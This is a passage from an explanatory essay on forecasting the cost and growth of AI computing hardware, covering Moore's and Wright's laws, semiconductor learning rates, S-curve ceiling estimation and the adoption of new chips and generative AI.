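The differences between the first five models were small compared with the errors they all made. With any of them, a typical forecast was off by roughly a quarter after five years, by half after ten, and by a factor of nearly three after twenty. Goddard's model, which explains falling costs by economies of scale, did only a little worse than Wright's. Some of the cost reductions that look like the result of learning may therefore come from larger factories.

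The models with two explanatory variables did worse because they had more freedom to fit noise in the data. This matters most for Nordhaus's model, the only one that includes both time and experience. When the two rise together, a regression can't separate their effects on progress. The estimated effects may fit past data well but predict poorly as soon as the trend in production changes.

Lafond and colleagues also found that Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, for which they had few forecasts. Their test favored Wright's law by using each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster has to guess. Errors in that guess could easily cancel such a small advantage. For business-as-usual forecasts, they consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate.

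### How far off a trend can be

A forecast also needs a range, which Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out in *How predictable is technological progress?* by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shock is permanent, so the next year's change starts from the new level, whereas in an ordinary regression cost returns to the trend line after a shock.

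The forecast simply extends the average past change from the latest value. The standard error of the forecast, measured in logarithms, is

error = K × √(h + h²/n)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, h is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The term h comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The term h²/n comes from not knowing the true drift, and shrinks with more data. Even an endless record would leave the first term untouched.

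For example, a forecast of computing per dollar five years ahead might use only five past changes, which averaged 49% growth a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line gives K = 0.32 for this rate of progress. The actual record for AI chips is even shorter, but it suggests a similar value. Price-performance rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, and the standard deviation of those two changes, in logarithms, is 0.31.

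The standard error is then

0.32 × √(5 + 25/5) = 1.01

Half of the forecast's variance comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the drift. The central forecast is 1.49^5, or 7.3 times as much computing per dollar. Because K is estimated from five changes, the range uses Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. With four degrees of freedom, 90% of outcomes lie within 2.13 standard errors of the central forecast, a factor of 8.6 in either direction. The 90% interval runs from 0.85 to 64 times, and the 50% interval from 3.5 to 15 times. With 33 past changes instead of five, the 90% interval would narrow to between 2 and 27 times.

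Compounding the limits of Epoch AI's confidence interval, 36% and 66% a year, gives a much narrower range than these, a factor of 4.7 to 12.6 after five years. That interval does not account for shocks during those five years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 improving technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from five past changes, and the errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts. But the mean squared errors were about twice as large as the uncorrected formula predicts, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. Correcting for this makes the standard error in the example about 28% larger, although the correction is only approximate for so short a record.

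They also made a forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. On that trend, the price in 2019 would have been about $0.45. Our World in Data gives the actual price as $0.38, well within the expected range.

Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether such forecasts are biased in one direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was somewhat slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which forecasts from Moore's law, Wright's law and experts mostly underestimated cost reductions. It also describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from the next four years fell within the prediction intervals, though four years is a short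 test for a trend that had lasted more than four decades.

### A learning rate for AI chips

Sahal's equation makes it easy to calculate a learning rate for AI chips. The cost of computing falls at a rate of 0.40 a year. If cumulative computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Then

b = 0.40 / 0.92 = 0.435

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.435), or 26%. Epoch AI's range for price-performance growth gives learning rates from 21% to 32%. If price-performance at a fixed 8-bit format grows only 40% a year, the learning rate is 22%.

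These figures measure experience in units of computing, but factories make chips, and the world's computing capacity grows through faster chips as well as more of them. If the cumulative number of chips grows 1.6-fold a year, as in the leading AI supercomputers, then g is only 0.47, b is 0.85 and the learning rate is 44%.

Both learning rates describe the same history. Cumulative computing doubles 1.32 times a year and gets 26% cheaper with each doubling, which makes it 33% cheaper each year. The cumulative number of chips doubles only 0.68 times a year, so the same 33% requires a larger fall per doubling. As long as both kinds of growth continue at these rates, the forecast is the same whichever unit is used.

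Measuring cost per chip, as well as counting production in chips, gives a third answer. If total computing grows 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips 1.6-fold, the average chip gets 56% faster each year. Computing per dollar grows only 49%, so the price of a chip must rise by about 5% a year. Wright's law originally meant that the cost of making one more of the same thing falls as more are made, and in that sense AI chips have no positive learning rate. Buyers still get more computing per dollar because the speed of a chip rises faster than its price.

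The best unit for cumulative production depends on what people learn from. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s of computing capacity, but packaging one doesn't give TSMC 2.5 times as much practice. For manufacturing, the number of wafers or chips is a better measure of experience. Using computing capacity to measure experience is also circular. When a designer makes a chip faster, the cost of computing falls and cumulative capacity rises, so better design automatically looks like learning from production.

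All three calculations use prices, but Wright's law describes costs. A change in Nvidia's high margins could therefore be mistaken for several years of learning, or could hide that much learning.

### Learning measured in chip factories

Economists have estimated learning in semiconductor production more directly, but the best-known figure, 28%, is poorly supported. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traces it to a US Commerce Department calculation based on average prices of all kinds of integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975. The calculation didn't account for anything else that might have lowered prices in those years.

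Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no figures for production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares with a model of competition. This let them separate falling costs from margins that shrink as rivals enter the market. The learning rate was between 10% and 27% for individual products and averaged 20%.

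Most of this learning consists of making fewer defective chips. Early in a product's life, as many as 90% of chips may be defective, and with experience the share can fall below 10%. Raising the share of good chips from 10% to 90% divides the cost of each good chip by nine, about as much as ten doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate. A manufacturer can make that gain only once per product, because the share of good chips can't exceed 100%.

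Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of the next in only two of the seven generations, and only slightly. Yet Lafond and colleagues' estimate for DRAM over 37 years implies a learning rate of 38%, nearly twice the average within a generation. The long-run rate is probably higher because each new generation stored many more bits on a chip. That progress came from new designs and processes, and practice with the old ones may have contributed little.

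More recent data cover foundries, factories such as TSMC's that make chips for other companies. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) estimated a learning rate of around 22% from data for 2004 to 2019. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that experience with one technology helped a foundry with others. They too inferred costs from prices, and because their data identified foundries only by country, they had to treat each country as a single producer.

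Both studies found that companies learn from each other across borders. In the DRAM industry, a company learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it made itself, wherever the rival was. Goldberg and colleagues estimated much weaker learning when they left out foreign experience. They suspect that customers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge between foundries, which governments can prevent by restricting technology transfers.

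*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning to deliberate work on raising yields, rather than to production volume alone. Some of what engineers learn is specific to the plant where they developed a process, and the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. Engineers at TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Japan may therefore have to relearn part of what their colleagues in Taiwan already know.

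The effect of a 22% learning rate on the cost of AI chips depends on which production counts as experience. If only AI chips count, and their number grows 1.6-fold a year, learning lowers manufacturing costs by about 16% a year. But AI chips use only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers. If foundries learn equally from every wafer they process, and TSMC's total output grows by at most 10% a year, learning lowers the cost of logic by only about 3% a year. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are closer to the first case, because AI chips use most of their supply.

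### Is it learning at all?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, doubts that anyone can read a learning rate off a chart of cost against production. His objection, in Nordhaus (2014), *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, is that the method confuses learning with progress from outside the industry, such as better scientific knowledge or cheaper inputs. Suppose that outside progress lowers costs at a rate s, and learning adds b × g. Costs then fall at the rate

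r = s + b × g

A forecaster who attributes all improvement to learning divides r by g and gets b + s/g, which is too high whenever s is positive. The error is larger when production grows more slowly.

The result can be absurd, as it is for milk. Lafond and colleagues' data track a measure of milk's performance instead of its cost. It improved by 2% a year over 78 years, while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year. The fitted learning rate of 83% implausibly implies that dairy farmers would cut their costs by about five sixths each time they doubled their cumulative production. Farmers presumably benefited from better breeding, feed and machinery, which would have arrived however much milk they produced.

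The same error could account for most of the 44% learning rate for AI chips. If the true rate is 22% and the number of chips is the right measure of experience, learning lowers the cost of computing by 16% a year. Outside progress would then have to lower it by another 21% a year to produce the total fall of 33%. Outside progress would include chip design, shorter number formats and new manufacturing processes.

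Falling costs may also increase cumulative production, because customers buy more of a chip when it gets cheaper. A chart of cost against cumulative production looks the same whichever one causes the other.

The best reply to both objections comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied the costs of American military products in those years. Our World in Data reports that prices fell faster as wartime production surged, and more slowly again once it ended. Its article concludes that experience drove the decline, but the study itself attributes the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall to experience will therefore overestimate the effect of experience by a factor of about two.

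Some evidence also favours elapsed time. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who noted large improvements in technologies that manufacturers had hardly begun to produce. Production experience can't explain progress in a laboratory, although the prospect of future sales may explain why a company pays for the research.

### What happens if production stops growing

The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Costs keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but the fall slows under Wright's law because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues could not compare the laws in this situation because their data contained too few technologies that had reached it.

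The two methods would give very different forecasts for AI chips if production stopped growing. When cumulative production of computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 60% of the total. If production then stays at that level, the total quadruples in five years. At a learning rate of 26%, those two doublings multiply computing per dollar by only 1.8, compared with 7.3 under Moore's law.

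The table shows how many times as much computing a dollar would buy after production stopped growing. The last column assumes a 22% learning rate, with production counted in chips, and outside progress that continues at its old pace.

| Years of flat production | Moore's law | Wright's law, experience in computing | Wright's law, experience in chips | Learning and outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
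| 1 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 3.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 1.8× | 2.4× | 4.6× |
| 10 | 54× | 2.3× | 3.8× | 17× |

The choice of unit now matters as well. Most of the gap between the two columns for Wright's law comes from their learning rates, which were interchangeable only while growth was steady. The columns also describe slightly different slumps, since a constant number of chips still provides more computing each year if the chips get faster.

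The wartime evidence makes the combined forecast the most plausible of the four, but its learning rate comes from foundries that mostly made other chips. The AI chip data cover three years of rapid growth, so nobody can use them to separate the effect of elapsed time from that of cumulative production.

One episode in those years fits Wright's law poorly. Manufacturers gained experience fastest during the sales surge of 2023, but price-performance hardly changed until Blackwell arrived, when sales growth had already slowed. Blackwell's timing depended on years of design work. Over a year or two, price-performance clearly depends more on when new chips are released than on cumulative sales. The episode is weak evidence about longer periods, partly because scarcity kept the H100's price high in 2023, and any savings from experience may have raised Nvidia's margin instead of lowering prices.

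If production stopped growing, Moore's law would probably be the better guide for the first two or three years, because much of the coming progress is already under way. Nvidia would already have designed its next chips, and TSMC's new processes take five to seven years to develop. After that, progress would slow and Wright's law would fit better, because factories would gain experience more slowly and companies with flat sales would have less money and less reason to develop new chips. Even the outside progress in the combined forecast might then slow, since chip sales pay for much of the research behind it.

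A milder slowdown also has a larger effect under Wright's law, because slower growth in spending reduces price-performance growth too. If capital spending grew only 23% a year, new capacity would still grow about 1.8-fold a year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law with a 26% learning rate, price-performance depends on the growth in capacity itself. If capacity settles into growing G-fold a year, price-performance grows G^0.435-fold, so

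G = 1.23 × G^0.435

which gives G = 1.44. Price-performance would then grow only 17% a year. After five years of such growth, new capacity would be about 6 times its starting level, compared with about 20 times under Moore's law.

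## S-curves and the problem of estimating the ceiling

Moore's law and Wright's law set no limit on progress, whereas an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. An S-curve is more realistic over the long run, since nobody can buy chips without limit. But its forecast depends on the height of the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate while growth is still fast.

### The logistic curve and its variants

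The most common S-curve, the logistic, is exponential growth that slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling is already filled. If Q is capacity, L is the ceiling and k is the rate at which capacity would grow without a limit, then

dQ/dt = k × Q × (1 − Q/L)

The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling that is still unfilled. It is close to 1 at the start, so capacity grows at almost the full rate k. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of k. Solving the equation gives

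Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the curve's steepness, and t0 is the date when capacity reaches half the ceiling. Yearly additions to capacity are largest at t0, the inflection point, and the curve is symmetric about it. If capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year without a ceiling, k is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and capacity takes 4.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

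The Gompertz curve is an asymmetric variant, in which growth slows with the logarithm of the remaining distance:

Q(t) = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t0)))

A Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, and the second half of its climb takes longer than the first. The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of ceiling. If capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year today and the ceiling is 100 times today's level, capacity in five years would be 51 times today's level on a logistic curve but only 18 times on a Gompertz curve. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) compiled 120 histories of technologies and found that a curve between these two fitted best, with its inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling.

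The Bass model describes how buyers adopt a product. It separates people who decide independently from people who imitate earlier buyers:

dN/dt = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

In 1969, Frank Bass, a marketing analyst, published a model of how customers adopt a new product, either independently or by imitation. Remaining customers adopt at a rate of p + qN/m, where p is the rate of independent adoption, q is the strength of imitation, N is the number of people who have adopted the product and m is the number who eventually will. If p is 1% and q is 40% a year, the rate is 1% a year at the start and 21% a year once half the market has adopted. If p is zero, the model reduces to a logistic curve. According to Communications of the ACM, the model is appealing because managers might use it to estimate the size of a market and the date of fastest growth from the first sales. The model suits products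 that each customer adopts once, so it applies better to the number of companies using AI than to the number of chips they buy.

### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

It is hard to estimate a ceiling from early sales because curves with very different ceilings start out almost the same. Suppose again that underlying growth is 2.5-fold a year. If the ceiling is 100 times today's capacity, capacity is at 1% of the ceiling, and the present growth rate is 0.99 × 0.916 = 0.907, or 2.48-fold a year. If the ceiling is only 10 times today's capacity, the rate is 0.90 × 0.916 = 0.825, or 2.28-fold a year. The two forecasts soon diverge widely, as shown in the table, which gives capacity as a multiple of today's.

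| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100 times | Ceiling at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 98 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 99 | 10 |

Measurements of growth aren't precise enough to tell these cases apart. A growth factor of 2.48 is only 9% higher than one of 2.28, but Epoch AI's first estimate of growth in chip sales had a 90% interval from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, with the upper end 52% higher than the lower.

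Even a perfect measurement of present growth wouldn't reveal the ceiling, because nobody knows how fast growth would be without one. Growth of 2.28-fold a year could mean that a process that would otherwise grow 2.5-fold has reached a tenth of its ceiling, or that a 2.28-fold process is still far from any ceiling. A forecaster has to look for a slowdown. In the first case, growth would have fallen from 2.48-fold to 2.28-fold over the past three years, a change that a single product launch could hide.

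A slowdown appears earlier in yearly additions than in the total stock. On a logistic curve, the growth rate of additions is k × (1 − 2Q/L), which falls twice as fast as the stock's growth rate. In the example, additions would now be growing 2.45-fold a year with the distant ceiling and 2.08-fold with the near one. That gap is easier to detect than the gap in the stock's growth, but sales figures are also more erratic than the total stock.

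Slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that a ceiling is near. Additions of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, because an unusual surge had ended. A forecaster in early 2024 who read the slowdown as the bend of a logistic curve with an underlying growth rate of sixfold a year would have concluded that quarterly additions had reached half their ceiling and could at most double. They had quadrupled by the third quarter of 2025.

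Percentage growth can also keep slowing without capacity ever reaching a ceiling. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, compared exponential and logistic curves with a power law, which follows this pattern. If capacity is proportional to the fourth power of time, for example, it doubles between about years 10 and 12 and again by about year 14, with each doubling taking longer than the last. Over a short record, this looks much like the middle of an S-curve.

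### How well fitted ceilings have done

The standard rule of thumb for errors in estimating an S-curve's ceiling comes from simulations. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis created artificial data with known ceilings, added random errors and fitted some 35,000 logistic curves. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

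That is accurate enough to be useful, but the rule applies only when the data already cover half the curve, and a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't be sure that they do. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) also warned that fitted ceilings tend to be too low, and that errors in the data make this worse. To compensate, he made several fits and kept the one with the highest plausible ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

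Wagenvoort measured how biased early estimates of the ceiling are. In one test, he simulated 10,000 logistic histories, each with 50 yearly data points and random errors of about 10%, ending when the true curve had reached 5% of its ceiling. The median estimate put the ceiling at 0.4 times its true height, and half of all estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times. The true ceiling was therefore 20 times the latest level, while a typical fit put it at 8 times.

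That result came from a method matched to the errors in the data. With a common alternative, which minimises the squared errors in the raw figures, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. The estimated growth rate was about right throughout, because it depends mostly on the steepness of the early curve. Records of AI chip sales cover only about four years and have larger errors, so a ceiling fitted to them would probably be even less reliable.

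A logistic curve can fit past data closely and still give an unreliable estimate of the ceiling. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic curves fitted to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, meaning that it accounted for over 99% of the variation in the data, but the projected totals changed greatly when the researchers left out the most recent days.

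Solar power is a well-documented case of a ceiling estimated too low. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) fitted logistic curves to the world's installed solar and wind capacity up to 2015. It estimated ceilings of 314–397 gigawatts for solar and 640–832 for wind. By the end of 2025, the world had 2,397 gigawatts of solar, about six times the upper estimate, and 1,291 of wind, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights 2026*.

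Hansen and colleagues treated a falling growth rate as a clear sign of a logistic curve. In their data, solar capacity grew 75% in 2011 and 29% in 2015. But growth then averaged 26% a year for the next decade, so the growth rate had almost stopped falling when they made their forecast.

The same method worked for older technologies. When Hansen and colleagues used only data from before 1985, the fitted ceilings for nuclear power worldwide and hydropower in Europe came within 20% of the levels they later reached. Both had passed half of their eventual capacity by then, which is the condition in Debecker and Modis's rule.

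Ignoring the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to data up to 2015 and compared the forecasts for 2023 with wind and solar power's actual shares of the world's electricity.

| | Logistic forecast | Actual share | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.5% | 5.3% | 12% |
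| Onshore wind | 5% | 7% | 13% |

For both technologies, the actual figure fell between the two forecasts. The logistic was closer for wind, while for solar it was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the exponential was too high by a factor of 2.3. Jakhmola and colleagues did better with a model that uses data from countries that adopted the technologies early, forecasting 4.8% for solar and 7.8% for wind. AI hardware has no comparable group of early adopters, because most of the world's capacity is in one country and capacity is growing everywhere at the same time.

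### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A long exponential can consist of many S-curves, each of which levels off. Number formats are an example. When Nvidia introduces chips that work with numbers half as long, few buyers have them at first. As buyers switch, average speed rises along an S-curve with a ceiling of roughly twice the old speed. A second halving doubles the speed again, and a series of such steps looks like steady growth as long as there is a shorter format to move to.

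Price-performance also follows an S-curve within each chip generation. It jumped as buyers moved to Blackwell and had almost stopped rising by the end of 2025. A logistic curve fitted to that jump would have a ceiling only a little above the latest figure. That ceiling could be right for Blackwell and still be useless for forecasting 2030, because the 49% annual growth since 2016 came from a series of such jumps.

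The same pattern appears outside computing. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) describes how the energy of particle accelerators rose for decades mainly because physicists kept inventing new kinds of machine, rather than because they improved existing ones.

The end of such an exponential is hard to date because the flat part of a step looks the same whether or not another step follows. Modis calculated that the succession is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. So when the old technology has visibly slowed, its successor is still almost too small to show up in the data. If new generations arrive every two years, a forecaster may have to wait more than two years to learn whether a pause is permanent.

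A series of S-curves can also end gradually. When improvements multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add up, so each one that runs out removes only its own share. Suppose three improvements each raise capacity 1.36-fold a year, or 2.5-fold together. After one stops, capacity still grows 1.84-fold a year, and after two stop, 1.36-fold. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved more generally that the product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing, ever more slowly, until the last inflection point and then levels off.

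Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to AI models' time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR had found that these horizons were growing exponentially. A single logistic curve fitted the data up to November 2025 well and had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. When Ge and colleagues instead multiplied one curve for the basic model by another for its ability to reason, the second curve's inflection point came a year later, in June 2026. The estimated date of a slowdown depended heavily on how many S-curves they assumed.

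They presented both results to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as firm forecasts. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

### Ceilings on additions and on the stock

Forecasters also have to decide which quantity has the ceiling. Modis illustrates the choice with Microsoft's revenue. A logistic curve fitted to quarterly revenue levels off at a constant amount per quarter. If the curve is fitted to cumulative revenue instead, the total levels off, so quarterly revenue peaks and then falls toward zero.

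For AI chips, a permanent ceiling on cumulative sales makes little sense, because owners have to replace worn-out chips. A ceiling on yearly additions is more plausible. The stock would then keep growing by a constant amount each year until retirements caught up. Suppose additions level off at 70 million H100-equivalents a year when the stock is 120 million. Ignoring retirements, the stock would grow 58% in the first year and 37% in the second. If chips last five years, the stock would eventually settle at 350 million (5 × 70 million), almost three times its size when additions leveled off.

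Renewable power has followed something like this pattern in many countries. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that acceleration typically ends when wind or solar provides only about 3% of a country's electricity. Capacity then often grows fairly steadily for years, with occasional bursts when policy changes. A logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, so fitting one to this growth would put the ceiling near 6%. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues) estimated that the typical maximum national growth rate is 0.8% of total electricity supply per year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar.

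Chip factories can make only so many wafers per year, which puts a ceiling on additions to AI hardware. Electricity limits how many chips can run at once, which puts a ceiling on the stock in use. The IEA's forecast implies about 127 gigawatts for AI at the end of 2030. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that would run about 150 million H100-equivalents, between four and five times the mid-2026 total. But neither ceiling is fixed when capacity is measured in computing, because newer chips do more computing per wafer and per watt.

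A financial ceiling limits yearly spending, and therefore how much computing capacity can be added each year. That amount rises as the economy grows and as a dollar buys more computing. If data-centre spending grew 1.7-fold a year from its 2025 level, it would reach the ceiling in about 2028 if investors were willing to spend at most 2% of world output, or in about 2030 if they were willing to spend up to 5%.

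AI computing capacity is growing so fast that even a rough independent estimate of the ceiling helps to date the inflection point, where capacity reaches half the ceiling. With underlying growth of 2.5-fold a year, that point comes in 2.4 years if the ceiling is 10 times today's level, and in 5 years if it is 100 times. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* argues that forecasters should ask what causes the slowdown instead of looking for the best-fitting logistic curve. For AI hardware, that means estimating factory output, power and budgets directly.

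Demand could also set a ceiling, if customers had all the computing they were willing to pay for. This would limit the stock in use, and additions would fall to the amount needed to replace old chips and meet any remaining growth in demand. Lower prices or more useful models could raise the ceiling again. GPU rents help distinguish a demand ceiling from a physical one, because a shortage of chips or power pushes rents up, while saturated demand pushes them down and leaves chips idle. The rise in rents in early 2026 therefore suggests that demand was not the limit then.

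## Whether adoption follows an S-curve or has a tipping point

Forecasters who use an S-curve assume that adoption grows smoothly towards a ceiling, but some technologies may stall until enough people use them and then take off. Near such a tipping point, a temporary subsidy or shortage can determine whether adoption takes off, whereas on an S-curve it changes only how soon adoption reaches its ceiling.

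### What counts as a tipping point

A tipping point in the strict sense requires a threshold, self-sustaining growth beyond it, and resistance to reversal, so that adoption stays high after the original push ends. The steep middle of an S-curve meets only the second condition. Logistic growth is self-sustaining from the first users, with no level below which adoption dies out.

A small change to the logistic equation adds a threshold. If f is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, then

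df/dt = k × f × (f − a) × (1 − f)

where k sets the speed and a is the threshold. If a is 20%, a technology with a 19% share keeps losing users, while one with 21% grows towards 100%. To reverse that growth, something would have to push the share back below 20%.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a threshold can arise from individual decisions. Suppose that each of 100 companies will adopt a technology once a certain number of others have. One company needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first company adopts, then the second, and eventually all 100 do. But if the company that needed one other adopter instead needs two, nobody follows the first company. If a supplier then pays a second company to adopt, the other 98 follow. The supplier can then stop paying, because the second company has no reason to drop a technology that 99 others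 use.

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to competing technologies that become more valuable as more people use them, a property called increasing returns. Suppose some developers value chip A at 10 and chip B at 6, plus 0.1 for each user the chip already has. They will choose B once it leads by more than 40 users, since (10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40. Other developers prefer B from the start. If enough of them happen to arrive early and give B that lead, every later developer will choose B.

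These models suggest what to look for in real data.

| Observation | S-curve | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Small early groups of users | Grow steadily | Shrink without outside support |
| Percentage growth | Slows from the start | Speeds up after the threshold |
| Similar markets | Reach similar levels, at different times | Split into high and low adoption |
| A subsidy or low price ends | Use falls to what the new price supports | Use stays high |

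Rapid adoption today is weak evidence of a tipping point, because technologies have tended to spread faster over time. Increasing returns also don't guarantee rapid adoption. The telephone is a standard example of increasing returns, since it becomes more useful as other people get one, but Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that telephones took about six decades to reach 70% of American households, compared with about four for electricity.

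### Switching to a new chip

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed a simple test for cases where one technology replaces another. If the new technology's share follows a logistic curve up to 100%, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = k × (t − t0)

where t0 is the date when the old and new technologies have equal shares. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, should rise in a straight line. With a threshold, it rises at a rate of k × (f − a), so the line gets steeper as the technology spreads.

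Epoch AI's spending data allow this test for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The last two columns compare Blackwell only with the H100, H200 and H20, the Nvidia chips it was replacing.

| Quarter | Share of all AI chip spending | Log-odds | Share of Nvidia spending | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | −1.39 | 25% | −1.12 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | −0.12 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 0.42 | 77% | 1.19 |
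| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 0.92 | 91% | 2.33 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 1.33 | 99% | 4.36 |

For all spending, the line flattens. The log-odds rose by 1.27 in the first step and by only 0.41 in the last. Extrapolating from the first step would have given a share of 98% for the end of 2025 instead of 79%.

The line bends because Blackwell was replacing only Nvidia's older chips. Other companies' chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, made up 19–22% of spending in each of the five quarters, which limited Blackwell's share to about 80%. Among Nvidia's own chips, where Blackwell's share could reach 100%, a straight line fits much better and accounts for 98% of the variation. The final quarter lies above that line, but this isn't good evidence of acceleration. Log-odds are so sensitive to small changes in share near 100% that another $0.3 billion of spending on the older chips would have put that quarter on the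 line.

The same data cover most of the previous switch, from the A100 to the H100 and H200. The two newer chips' share of spending on all three rose from 71% in the first quarter of 2023 to 99% in the last quarter of that year. At the fitted rates, the H100 and H200 take about four quarters to go from 10% to 90% of sales, and Blackwell takes under three and a half. If Rubin follows the same pattern, it will account for most of Nvidia's sales within about a year of shipping in volume, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

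Neither switch needed a tipping point. Blackwell chips provided far more computing per dollar than the H100, so each buyer had a reason to switch regardless of what other buyers did. Nvidia also controlled how many chips of each generation it offered. Increasing returns may matter more in the competition between Nvidia and its rivals, because developers write software for the chips that most people use. If so, Nvidia's lead should grow, but the share of spending on other chips hardly changed during 2025.

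Developers take longer to change how they use chips than to buy new ones. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the number formats that developers used to train 272 notable models. Two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If the 8-bit format FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028, six years after the H100 introduced hardware support for it. Training with 4-bit numbers may follow if developers can keep it stable.

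Those dates are approximate because Epoch AI could not identify a format for another 565 models, and developers of recent leading models, who tend to adopt new formats early, often publish few technical details. Still, a chip's 4-bit speed clearly can't count as useful training capacity as soon as the chip ships.

### People and firms

Surveys of users show steady growth and no sudden take-off. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share rose by between 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points each quarter. Its log-odds rose by 0.10 a quarter on average, and that growth didn't consistently speed up.

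Extending that line backwards would put adoption at 29% when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, which is far too high, so adoption must have grown much faster in the 21 months before the survey began. The survey would have missed a tipping point in those months, but it would also have missed an ordinary rush to try a free new product.

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 53% adoption within three years of ChatGPT's launch, well above the rates for PCs and the internet at a similar age. It dates PCs from the IBM PC's launch in 1981 and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. The lead over PCs is smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, similar to the 25% who used PCs at a comparable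 stage.

David Deming and his colleagues copied the wording of the government's Current Population Survey to make the comparison fair. But that survey first asked about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 2001, so it has no figures for the internet's first six years (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The costs for new users also differed, since a household in 1984 had to buy a computer, while most people who try a chatbot already own a phone or computer and pay nothing.

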